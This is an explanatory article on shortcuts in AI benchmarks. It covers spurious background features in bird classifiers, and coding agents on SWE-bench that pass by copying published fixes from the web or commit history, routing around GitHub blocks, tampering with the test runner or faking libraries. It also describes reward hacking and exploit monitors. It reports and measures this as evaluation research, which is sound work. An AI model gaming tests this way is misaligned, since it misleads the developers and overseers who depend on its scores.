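# Removing shortcuts from AI systems: when benchmark scores fall, when they rise, and which score to act on

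## Shortcuts, exploits and the parts of a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Developers run an AI system on the tasks and treat the share it gets right as a measure of some ability, such as recognising objects in photographs or repairing software. Nobody can observe the ability directly, so the score is useful only to the extent that it reflects the ability. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, and they called how well a score reflects the ability or trait it is meant to measure construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the term to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. A good score on a benchmark with high construct validity is evidence that the model has the ability being tested. Without high construct validity, a good score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

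Shortcuts weaken the link. A shortcut is any route to a high score that does not use the ability the benchmark's designers set out to measure. Animals use shortcuts too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

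The natural response to finding a shortcut is to remove it. Removing the rats' shortcut made their score collapse, but with AI systems the measured score sometimes falls and sometimes rises, and a single change can lower one measure while raising another. Anyone deciding whether to release a system needs to know what goes into these scores to choose which one to act on.

### The bird and its background

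Take a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A program that assigns inputs to categories like this is a classifier, and it learns from labelled examples: thousands of photographs, each with the right answer attached. Training adjusts the classifier's internal settings θ, little by little, to make its average error on those examples as small as possible. In symbols, it minimises

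(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n is the number of photographs, xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the penalty for a poor answer.

The formula makes no distinction between the bird and what is behind it. If most of the waterbirds stand in front of water, then water predicts the label, and a classifier can do well by detecting water. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created this situation on purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing cut-out birds on chosen backgrounds. The background here is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that this kind of training favours such a feature when it is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn than the alternative. Despite the name, the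 correlation is real within the training photographs, and a classifier that uses it makes fewer mistakes on them.

Developers test a classifier on held-out data, which played no part in training or in choosing between versions of the model, because the classifier could have memorised the photographs it trained on. They usually get this data by splitting one large collection at random, so the test photographs come from the same distribution as the training photographs. This is matching data ("in-distribution" or "i.i.d." in the technical literature). A held-out test of this kind guards against memorising but doesn't show whether the classifier relies on backgrounds, because the waterbirds in the test set stand in front of water too.

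Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons are in the other two corners and are smaller. A program could sort them by shape, by number of white pixels or by position. All three rules work on data with the same patterns, so no amount of such data can show which rule a program has learned. Finding out requires shifted data, in which the correlations of the training data are weaker, absent or reversed. Examples are pictures with stars in the moons' corners or with large moons and, in the bird task, photographs of ducks in fields.

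### The bug and its published fix

The other kind of shortcut is an action the system takes. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps, and that ends the task itself. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures how well such agents repair software. Its tasks come from pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that the maintainers of popular open-source projects had accepted, and that both resolved a reported problem and changed the project's tests. For each task, the model receives the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to produce a patch.

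Grading is automatic. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. Most tasks also have many regression tests, which pass before and after the fix and catch patches that break something else. The model is not shown either set of tests, and its patch must pass all of them, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

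Such tests check only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. The bugs are also old, and their fixes are public. As Jain points out in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an agent with access to the web or to the project's stored history can sometimes look up the fix and copy it. Copying the fix is an exploit, an action that lets a model pass without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides exploits into two groups. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer, for instance by installing a newer version of the software that already contains the fix. In grader gaming, it takes advantage of a weakness in the scoring, for instance by commenting out the check that would have failed.

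People disagree about what counts as an exploit or as cheating. NIST, the US standards institute that houses the center, goes by the evaluator's intent. An unintended solution spoils the measurement, even if the instructions didn't forbid it and the model had no reason to know better. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a narrower definition, under which the action must fall outside the task's scope or break an explicit rule. Suppose a task's instructions leave an agent free to read the project's history, and it does. If the evaluator wanted to measure debugging, that would be an exploit under NIST's definition, but it might be hard to call it cheating under AISI's. NIST's definition is more useful for deciding what a score measures, while AISI's seems better suited to judging the model's conduct.

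### Training on test results

Developers also use hidden tests to train coding agents, and exploits do more lasting damage there. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, usually several times, and each attempt earns a reward. Training then makes the steps in well-rewarded attempts more likely and the steps in poorly rewarded ones less likely. In an older form of this method, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes a newer form, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which replaces the second model with a grader or a set of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is a prominent example. For programming problems, its developers ran the model's code against predefined test cases and added a reward of equal weight for presenting the answer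 in the right format. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them easy to exploit in large training runs.

Tests are harder to fool than a learned judge, but they are still a stand-in for what the developers want. The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) how it builds rewards from tests. An automated pipeline splits an accepted pull request into the fix and the accompanying tests, restores the code to its earlier state, and writes a script that returns pass or fail. The team keeps the script only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. This check is sensible, but it covers only two versions of the program, and an agent in training will produce thousands of others. Some wrong patches will pass (false positives) and some correct ones will fail (false negatives), and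 in both cases the model learns the wrong lesson. *The Verification Horizon* treats an exploited pass as a special false positive. In an ordinary false positive, the agent benefits from a gap in the tests by accident, whereas in an exploited pass it actively finds a way around them.

Training that rewards exploits is said to suffer from reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, with the proxy reward that training uses. Write J₁(π) for the total that a way of behaving π earns under the first, and J₂(π) for its total under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

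J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot earns a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns the robot 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns it 0, but those choices are worth 1 and 2 points to the owner. If the robot also earns a point for the bedroom, this conflict goes away, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance which omissions matter.

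Hidden tests also leave out how an agent reached its fix. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about verifiable rewards, which depend only on a checkable result. An agent that copies the published fix gets full marks, while one that diagnoses the bug correctly but slips on an edge case gets nothing, even though a developer who wants debugging skill would surely prefer the second agent.

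Researchers use the terms in this area loosely. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming and specification gaming among the near-synonyms, and Jain uses "reward hacking" for what a finished model does during a test. It is clearer to use "exploit" for the action and "reward hacking" for training that rewards it, because a model can exploit a test even if no training rewarded it for doing so.

### Splitting the score

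The usual benchmark figure is the headline score, H: the share of tasks passed, however the model obtained the pass. Some of those are exploited passes, which the grader accepted and the model got by an exploit. Call their share X. What remains is the clean score, C, the share of tasks passed with no exploit detected. Under the clean score an exploited pass counts as a failure. *The Verification Horizon* reports the same quantities under the names Resolved, Hacked Resolved and Clean Resolved. Since every pass is either exploited or clean,

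H = C + X.

If something changes between two runs, the changes add up in the same way:

ΔH = ΔC + ΔX.

Removing exploits makes ΔX negative. The headline score therefore rises only if the model gains more honest passes than it loses exploited ones.

In a hypothetical case, an agent attempts 100 bug-fixing tasks with access to the web and the project history. It passes 70, and the developers find from its logs that it solved 40 and copied the fix for 30. They block both sources and run the same agent again. It solves the same 40. Of the 30 it had copied, it now solves 12 and fails 18, and it still fails the 30 it failed before.

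| | Routes open | Routes closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score C | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Exploited passes X | 30% | 0% | −30 |
| Headline score H | 70% | 52% | −18 |

The headline score falls 18 points and the clean score rises 12, though the agent is the same in both runs. It could have solved those 12 tasks all along, but copying was available and it copied. For the headline score to rise, the agent would have needed more than 30 new honest passes. At most 30 could come from the tasks it used to copy, so at least one would have to come from the tasks it had failed even before copying was blocked. Barring luck, an unchanged agent won't manage that, but one that has learned something in the meantime might.

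The split is only as reliable as the method used to detect exploits. Developers generally rely on a monitor, a program or model that reads a training or test attempt and flags exploits. If the monitor misses an exploit that produced a pass, the pass counts toward C, and if it wrongly flags an honest pass, the pass counts toward X. H stays the same in either case. X also differs from the exploit rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model tries an exploit, whether or not it works. An agent that tampers with the tests and still fails counts toward the exploit rate but not toward X.

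Researchers cannot divide the bird classifier's score this way, because a single correct answer may depend partly on the beak and partly on the water, and there is no log of actions to search for exploits. To learn how far the classifier depends on the background, they have to change the photographs and measure how its accuracy changes.

### Where the shortcut comes out, and which accuracy moves

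Developers can remove a shortcut from the test environment, the training data or the training reward.

Evaluators can close the routes to the answer in the test environment without changing the model. Jain's team deletes the project history before the agent starts and blocks network access except to download listed software packages. A sealed rerun repeats a test on the same model under conditions like these, as in the second run in the table.

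Developers can change the training data so that the shortcut does not work while the model learns. For the classifier, this could mean adding photographs of waterbirds on land until the background no longer predicts the label. For a coding agent, it means cleaning up the practice tasks. The Qwen team removes from its training projects any changes that date from after the bug report's fix. The team does not consider this enough, because a more capable agent finds shortcuts that nobody thought to block, so it also changes the reward. A monitor checks each training attempt for patterns such as a search for the original pull request and penalizes any it finds, so that the agent no longer benefits from a shortcut that may still be available.

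Sealing a test changes only the measurement, while training on new data or with a new reward changes the model itself. The new model may have gained or lost real ability, and its accuracy can rise on one test and fall on another.

Suppose that 95% of the birds in a collection of photographs appear on their usual background, land or water. A rule that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time on data with the same proportion. It is right half the time on shifted data where every bird is equally likely to appear on land or water, and 5% of the time where 95% of the birds appear on the wrong background. Replacing it with a rule that looks only at the bird, and is right 90% of the time on any background, lowers accuracy by 5 points on the matching data but raises it by 40 points on the first shifted set and 85 on the second. Accuracy falls on the matching data because the background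 there gives real information about the bird, and ignoring that information lowers accuracy wherever it holds.

A sealed test keeps the same bugs and hidden tests and changes only what the agent can access. An agent that was penalised for copying during training may score lower than its predecessor on the open test, because it doesn't use published fixes that the older agent would have copied. Neither agent can copy on the sealed test, so the newer one will score higher there if the penalty led it to learn more debugging, and no higher if it learned only not to copy.

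## Closing leaks in the test while the model stays the same

A project's repository stores each change to its code as a commit. To set up a bug-fixing task, benchmark developers copy the repository into a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and restore the files to the commit just before the fix. The later commits stay in the container unless someone deletes them, so the agent may be able to find the published fix there.

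A model that Poolside, a coding-model company, was training with reinforcement learning gained about 20 points over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. It reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump, and then found that the stored history had caused it. The model was still changing that weekend, so some of the 20 points may have been real learning. Poolside did not publish a score for that version on a cleaned test, which would have shown how much.

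After the team deleted the later commits, agents searched GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. When the team then tried blocking GitHub, the agents turned to web archives, other code hosts and the registries that distribute finished software packages. Some of these searches failed, but the public web has many copies of a popular project.

Consulting the history is also a normal way to debug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a security tool for web pages. The bug report hinted that an earlier version had worked, so the agent searched the history for the issue number and found the fix. A developer given the same task would have done the same, and the paper blames the benchmark for leaving the fix in the history.

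The grading can leak too. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, the hidden tests ran in the same container the agent had just used, so anything the agent had altered there could affect the grade. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an extreme case, in which a scripted agent got full marks by tampering with the program that runs the tests, without editing any source code. In a milder case, some real agents that could not download a software library made a fake one outside their patch, and the tests accepted it.

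### Sealing the harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it through the tasks. To close leaks in it, evaluators have to deal with the history, the network and the grading separately.

The repository's history is the easiest leak to close. Jain's team and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) both give the agent a fresh repository with a single commit and restore the original history only for scoring. To close leaks through the network, evaluators can block known sources or block everything except a few permitted connections. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the first approach, blocking GitHub's addresses, and warns that more capable models may find a way around it. Poolside's experience suggests that they will. Dan and colleagues take the second approach and permit only a connection to the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes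 a similarly strict setup for an older benchmark, with no network access and no history after the original bug report.

To grade an agent, Dan and colleagues save its patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the container and run the tests there. Solutions that relied on the fake libraries passed in the agents' own containers but failed in the fresh ones, because the libraries were not part of the patch. A forgery inside the patch would still pass, so the team also searches patches for forgeries.

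It is hard to know when a harness has no leaks left. Testers usually check that the recorded exploit no longer works and that the reference solution still passes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that a task can pass both checks while another route to the same answer remains open.

### What Cursor found

The best-known sealed rerun comes from Jain's team at Cursor, which makes a code editor. The team had an auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting (Opus 4.8 Max). The auditor saw the problem and the whole attempt but not the result. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the accepted fix or the corrected file online, and in 9% it found the fix in the repository's history.

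With both routes closed, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. OpenAI's GPT models generally lost less than Opus 4.8 Max. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points depending on the effort setting, while Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1.

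Cursor has a commercial interest in this study because it sells Composer, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as the one Cursor has. Still, the results don't favor Cursor. Its own model had the largest drop in the study, and Composer compares less well with its rivals in the sealed harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by almost 3 points in the standard harness but trailed it by more than 4 in the sealed one, so someone choosing between them on that benchmark would pick a different model depending on the harness.

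### The recovery rate

If 63% of a model's passes were copied, one might expect the score to fall by 63% once copying is impossible. It fell by about a sixth, because the model could solve most of those tasks anyway. The recovery rate, r, is the share of exploited passes that the same model still passes in a sealed rerun. If every clean pass stays a pass and every failure stays a failure, then

sealed score = C + rX, and the drop = (1 − r)X,

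with the clean score C and the exploited passes X both taken from the open test.

For Opus 4.8 Max, X is 63% of 87.1, or about 54.9 points, which leaves 32.2 for C. The sealed score of 73.0 is 40.8 points above C, and those points must come from tasks on which the model had previously copied. So r is 40.8/54.9, or about 74%.

Dan and colleagues give a more direct count, which does not depend on what happened to the honest passes. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, a recovery rate of 68%. The other 114 tasks are worth about 16 points on a 731-task benchmark, while all 351 are worth 48.

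*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, allows a rougher estimate because its early runs had network access by mistake. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, and Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, about 70% of the attempts that passed with a copied fix would also have passed without network access. That assumption is doubtful, since an agent may well look for the answer when it is stuck. The paper discarded all the pass rates from these runs.

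The three estimates are close, but there are several reasons not to treat 70% as a constant.

The same agent can, by chance, pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired version of the benchmark, blocks access to code hosts. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures there, while 15 failures became passes. The model failed those 15 tasks when it could reach the answer and passed them when it couldn't, most likely through luck. Some of the 186 new failures were presumably bad luck too. Chance would not change the Cursor estimate much. If 5% of the honest passes had failed on the rerun, the recovery rate would be 77% instead of 74%, and if 10% of the original failures had turned into passes, it would be 72%.

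Sealing keeps the model from fetching a fix but not from remembering one it saw in training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. After sealing, the model may therefore pass some of the copied tasks from memory, so the share it could have worked out for itself may be lower than the share it passes.

The recovery rate should also depend on the model, since a strong model is probably more likely than a weak one to copy a fix it could have written itself. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, 2026) offers a hint of this. It estimates that Qwen3-Coder Next, an open-weight model, passed 18.1% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks by using leaked history. The model's score fell by 14.4 points once the team removed the leak. That implies a recovery rate of only about 20%, though the true rate would be higher if the estimate missed some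 of the copying.

At least for the strong models, neither score from the open test is a good guide to debugging ability. The headline score of Opus 4.8 Max is 14 points above its sealed score, while its clean score, which counts every copied task as a failure, is 41 points below the sealed score. The two open-test scores are therefore loose bounds at best.

### Closing one route at a time

Cursor blocked the web and the commit history together, while Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the history alone. They kept the internet off and ran each model five times on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, first in the public containers and then in copies with identical files but no later commits. Of the 13 models in their main comparison, only three lost more than about a point: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Two Gemini models scored half a point or so higher without the leak, well within the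 noise.

| Model | Routes closed | Open | Sealed | Drop | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | Web and history | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | Jain |
| Composer 2.5 | Web and history | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | Jain |
| Opus 4.6 | History | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Sonnet 4.6 | History | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | Gupta and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | History | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | Gupta and colleagues |
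| Qwen3-Coder Next | History | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 | Gupta and colleagues |

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when Cursor closed both routes, but almost 7 points when Amazon closed only one. This is probably because the two teams used different harnesses and prompts. Jain notes that attempts to exploit the test became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

To measure how much a prompt can matter, Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to consult the project's history before editing any file, which many developers would consider good advice. The score of Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without the later commits or the extra instruction, it scored 49.7%, so the gap is about 2 points or about 17, depending on whether the prompt includes that instruction. A large gap shows that a particular combination of model, prompt and harness used the leak,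 but a small gap doesn't prove that the model never would.

The direction of the effect is much more consistent than its size. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing later commits, and none scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Each configuration ran only once, and 2 points is six tasks, so the smallest drop could easily be chance. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on code for video games, compared paired runs of five configurations with the network open and sealed. Four retrieved the original project's source code, and all four scored higher with the network open.

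### What else a sealed test takes away

Part of a drop in score may be unrelated to copying. Developers often look things up, and an agent without a network cannot read the documentation for an unfamiliar library. Adams and colleagues had this problem when they blocked GitHub. Their setup needed the site to install software, and agents had good reasons to read other projects' source code there. One agent working on a graphics task found a small published program that solved a similar problem. The program had inspired the task but was not its solution. The team did not think it could dismiss this as cheating, because relating new problems to solved ones is a large part of software engineering.

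Cruder methods also remove information that agents could use legitimately. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access and the commands for reading project history, and concedes that agents may miss links and images that were part of the bug report. Where the history commands can't be blocked in advance, the evaluators search the record afterwards and fail any successful run that used one. An agent that read an old commit to understand the code and then wrote its own fix would fail under this rule, so its score would understate its ability.

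The Amazon comparison mostly avoids this problem. Earlier history remained available in both conditions, the internet was off in both, and only the commits from after the bug disappeared. It is harder to rule out for Cursor, whose sealed harness allowed no general browsing. The fact that Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in the same harness suggests that documentation was not worth much on these tasks, although newer models may make more use of it. If some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost were due to missing documentation, then its recovery rate is higher than 74%. (Whether agents should have open access in actual use is a separate matter, and it depends on the job.)

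Developers can also leave the routes open and tell the agent not to copy. Adams and colleagues added this instruction to their prompts. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to copying, exploits became less common but did not stop. The instruction also made it fairer to penalise the copying that remained.

### Repairing tests that reject correct answers

A benchmark can also fail an agent that did the job. Fixing that kind of error raises the score, again with no change to the model.

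OpenAI looked for such errors in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it published in 2024 after engineers screened out the unfair ones. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the hidden tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

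OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above about 84% without cheating. Yet Gupta and colleagues measured Claude Opus 5 at 96.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the internet off. At that score it fails about 17 tasks, so it must pass at least 65 of the 82.

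GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It may be good at guessing what the maintainers intended, and some of the flawed tasks may only be very hard, but memory is also a plausible explanation. On one of the 31, the tests required an option that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the tasks, and all three could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some of them. Faulty tests lower the score, but models that have seen the answer are the most likely to pass them, which raises the score again. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

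OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, less than five months later, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. An automated pipeline with a final human check had counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers had counted 249. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying fixes from the project history.

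Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, then tried to repair it. They fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so the work touched 480 in all. Some of the defects had made tasks too hard and others had made them too easy:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect of the defect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grader or container | 228 | 19 | Mostly too low |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Too low |
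| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 had defects of the kinds that fail correct work, and 56 had defects that make a task too easy. The first number is probably too high as a measure of harm, because most of the grader repairs narrowed a test run to the relevant part of the project, and many of those repairs may never have changed a result.

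Some repairs changed the grade of a patch that was already correct. In one task, any proper fix had to update a sample settings file that the hidden tests also had to change. The old grader could not reconcile the two edits, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs for the models Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 on the old version and none on the new one. Other repairs changed what the agent built. A task about listing the applications installed on a Mac required the name "Sample", but most readers would have taken the instruction to mean "Sample.app". No system had solved it, but all five systems tested did once the instruction included the missing detail.

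Adding details to the instructions could raise scores simply by making the tasks easier, so the team set rules to prevent this. An instruction could state the behaviour that the tests check but not how the original fix achieved it, and nobody could rewrite a hidden test to suit an instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. Some tasks may still have become easier than intended, but a requirement that nobody could have known about was never a good test of debugging.

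Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks left in the repaired benchmark, with the network closed and every patch graded in a fresh container. Gupta and colleagues had measured it at 79.5% on the original 731, with the later commits still in the containers. Discarding 89 bad tasks does not account for the whole difference, because even if Opus 5 had failed all of them, it would have solved only about 91% of the rest. The two teams used different harnesses, so the remaining 9 points are not all due to repairs. Still, the score rose by 20 points while the test became much harder to exploit. Measuring how much the repairs and the sealing each contributed would require runs that introduce them one at a time.

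## Why dropping a predictive correlation lowers accuracy on matching data

Sealing a coding test doesn't change the agent, but retraining a classifier to ignore the background leaves it with less information to predict from. Its loss of accuracy on matching data depends on how much information the background adds to the rest of the photograph.

### A worked example

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that a classifier has two clues. One is the bird's shape, which points to the right class 80% of the time. Shape is a core feature, a property that the designers want the classifier to use. The other clue is the background, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. Suppose also that the two are independent given the label, so that an oddly shaped waterbird is no more likely than any other waterbird to be standing on land. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023)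 calls features like these complementary. Multiplying the percentages gives four cases:

| Shape | Background | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% |
| Wrong | Right | 19% |
| Right | Wrong | 4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% |

The shape and background clues conflict in 23% of the photographs, and the background is right in 19 of every 23 conflicts. The best rule therefore always follows the background, whatever the shape, and scores 95%. Without the background, the best rule follows the shape and scores 80%, which is 15 points lower.

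Let q be the share of photographs in actual use whose background agrees with the label. The classifier that follows the background scores q, and the one that follows shape scores 80% whatever q is. Their scores are equal at q = 0.8. If q falls to 0.5, the shape classifier scores 30 points higher. A test on matching data isn't enough to choose between them, because it only measures accuracy at q = 0.95.

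The averages also don't show how much accuracy differs between groups. The background classifier gets 100% where the background agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees, while the shape classifier gets 80% in both groups. Removing the background lowers average accuracy on matching data by 15 points but raises worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, by 80 points.

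### When removal must cost accuracy

Write Y for the label, Z for the core features and S for the spurious feature. The best possible accuracy is

E[maxᵧ P(Y = y | Z)] with the core features alone, and

E[maxᵧ P(Y = y | Z, S)] with both.

The best accuracy using both Z and S cannot be lower than the best accuracy using Z alone, since a classifier can ignore S. It is higher if S still carries information about the label once Z is known, and if that information is strong enough to change the best guess on some inputs. If the background had agreed with the label only 70% of the time, the best guess would have followed shape whenever the two conflicted, and removing the background would not have lowered accuracy. But the classifier could no longer have been more confident when the two agreed. Most classifiers train on a penalty that takes confidence into account, so training would favour using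 the background even then. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear model, in which the best classifier for one environment uses any informative feature of that environment, including those that change elsewhere.

If the feature S adds nothing once Z is known, the best possible accuracy is the same with or without S. A trained model may still lose accuracy when S is removed.

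### Removing a feature that adds no information

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when neither of two known reasons applies. The first reason is that the core features may be noisy or incomplete, as in the bird example. The second is that the attempt to erase the spurious feature may damage the core features. Khani and Liang construct a case that excludes both, and removal can still hurt accuracy there.

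Khani and Liang analyse a linear regression without noise. The core features z fully determine both the target, y = θ\*·z, and the spurious feature, s = β\*·z. The model is overparameterised, which here means that it has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm solution, based on earlier findings about gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

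Take two core features, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. There is a single training example, in which z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, and its squared weights add up to 4. A model with s can split the work, with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of only 2. Training therefore prefers the split. Substituting for s gives

ŷ = z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

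Although z₂ never varied in the training data, the model with s in effect gives it a weight of α. The true weight is 2, and the model without s uses 0. Removing s therefore increases the error for any α between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to 2 than 0 is. The model with s is exactly right on every input when α = 2, but worse than the model without s when α = −2.

The general result has the same form. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover. The weight on the spurious feature is

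w = θ\*ᵀΠβ\* / (1 + β\*ᵀΠβ\*).

Let a and b be the parts of y and s that come from directions the training data did not cover. The model without s misses a altogether, so its error is E[a²]. The model with s estimates a as wb, so its error is E[(a − wb)²]. Removal hurts exactly when

w²E[b²] < 2wE[ab].

Removing the spurious feature s lowers accuracy only if, roughly, the target and s are related in the same way in the directions unseen in training as in the seen ones. This relationship is averaged over the test data, so the effect of removal can differ between groups. In an example with three core features, the true weights are all 2, and a model that uses s implicitly gives the two unseen features weights of 2 and −2. Removing s then lowers accuracy for groups that vary mostly in the first unseen feature and raises it for groups that vary mostly in the second.

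Classifiers also seem to tend towards solutions that require less memorising. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that a large model can fit every training example by following the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions. If the exceptions are few, this takes less memorising than following a noisier core feature would.

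### Balanced data and second shortcuts

Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can either raise or lower the error, even when the data is balanced so that the feature no longer predicts the label. For any fixed values of the spurious feature s and the label y in the training and test sets, balanced or not, removing s lowers the error for some core features and raises it for others, unless one of s and y is a constant multiple of the other.

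In a small example, the target is y = z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both have s = 1, but y is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so s gives no information about y. The minimum-norm solution still gives s a weight of 1/3, because that makes the sum of the squared weights smaller. On the test input (0, 2, 1, 0), where s and y are both 1, the model with s predicts −1/3 and the model without it predicts 0, which is closer to the target. On (0, −2, 1, −4), s and y are also both 1, but the model with s predicts 1 and the model without it predicts 0.

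Removing one spurious feature can also increase the reliance on another. Suppose two spurious features, s₁ and s₂, both equal 1 in the only training example, where the target is 2. The minimum-norm solution gives each a weight of 2/3 when both are available, but the weight on s₁ rises to 1 when s₂ is removed. In Khani and Liang's example, this moves the implicit weight on one unseen core feature from −2 to −3, further from its true value of 2. It also improves the estimate for another unseen feature, from −2 to 0, so here too some groups gain and others lose.

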